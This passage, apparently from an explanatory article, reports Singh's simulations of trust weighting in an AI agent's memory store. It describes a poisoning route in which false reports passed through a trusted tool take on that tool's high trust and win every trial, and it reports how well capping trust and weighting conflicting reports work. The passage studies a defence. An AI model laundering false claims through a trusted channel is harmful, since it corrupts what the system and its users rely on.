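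It also has to carry the source's trust level along with the claim. When Singh passed the false reports through a trusted tool that gave them its own high trust level, they won in every trial. They failed again only when each report kept the trust level of its original source. B's restatement of the forum post should likewise have the post's trust level rather than B's. Singh's simulation assumed that the system knew the original source and the right trust level for each channel. In practice, this requires recording each entry's root sources.

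The cap can also suppress correct information. When a correct update arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where the store held many conflicting reports. If a system gave everything from the web the same low trust, the provider's documentation would get no more weight than the forum post. Setting trust separately for each site would avoid this mistake.

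Weighting reports by reliability is worth the effort only where they conflict. On 385 ordinary questions about long conversations, Singh found that keeping the newest value did about as well as the full Bayesian update. On constructed cases with contradictory statements, weighting them by how confidently they were worded gave the right value every time, compared with 67% for keeping the newest value and 46% for choosing the most frequent. A language model that read all the statements was right 90% of the time. Singh had made the confident statements true in those cases, and in another set where they were false, weighting by confidence never gave the right value.
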